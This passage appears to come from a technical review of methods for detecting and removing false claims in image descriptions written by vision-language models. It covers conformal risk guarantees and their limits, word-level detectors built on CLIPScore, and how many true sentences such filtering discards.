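This guarantee holds for any score, however poor, but only if the new images, prompts and descriptions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. A new describing model or a different kind of photograph therefore requires new calibration. The labels must also be right. GPT-5.4 supplied them for two of the three tasks in the study, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of 372. The guarantee applies to the average, so a particular description can contain many more false claims.

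The guarantee does not limit how many true claims the system deletes, and a description with every claim deleted has zero risk. Suppose a system deletes everything from half of the descriptions and leaves 30% of the claims false in the rest. The average risk is 15%, which meets the 17% limit, even though 30% of the claims that users see are false. With a poor scoring method, the system therefore tends to meet the guarantee by deleting more claims.

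*Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses an earlier version of this approach, which meets its target by deleting low-confidence claims and sometimes withholding the whole answer. GPT-4o-mini needed far fewer deletions than the other models because more of its claims were true. A better describing model therefore makes each flag less likely to be right, but it also reduces the number of deletions needed to reach a fixed error limit. GPT-5, with 6.5% of its sentences wrong, would roughly meet a 10% limit without deleting anything.

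The study also included a baseline that deletes 10% of the claims at random, which a useful score has to beat by a wide margin. For Llama 3.2 11B, this baseline removed 9.9% of the false claims, and the reported F1 of 12.1% implies that about 84% of the claims it deleted were true.

Conformal methods can also set thresholds for single words. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* describes a detector that hides words in a caption and measures how CLIPScore changes. If the score rises when "green" is hidden, "green" probably doesn't fit the image. The detector averages these changes for each word, maps the average to a fixed range and flags the word if the result exceeds a calibrated threshold. But calibration can't add information that CLIPScore lacks. For example, CLIPScore doesn't reliably reflect whether a caption gives the right number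 of objects.

### What false alarms cost

Deleting suspicious text can make descriptions much shorter. Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of GPT-4o's sentences that a judge scored highest, which would cut the average description from 6.4 sentences to about 1.3. Their figures imply that they discarded about 79% of the correct sentences, and that about 91% of the discarded sentences were correct.

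Another experiment suggests that discarding many true captions can do little harm to training when plenty of others remain. The researchers trained CLIP on about one million of five million generated captions, selected either at random or by Qwen3-VL's scores. They measured how often the right image was among the top five results for a caption. On COCO, the figure was 58.6% with the filtered captions and 56.3% with the random ones. On Flickr8k, a smaller set of captioned photographs, it was 84.1% against 81.7%. The success rate for finding the right caption for an image was also higher with the filtered captions on COCO, at 77.1% against 75.8%, but slightly lower on Flickr8k, at 93.0% against 93.6%.

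False alarms do less harm if the correction method tends to keep real objects in the description. When Jiang and colleagues edited LLaVA's image tokens to remove real objects, only 7% of those objects disappeared from the new caption. After a false alarm, this kind of edit would therefore usually leave the real object in the caption, whereas deleting the flagged words would always remove it.
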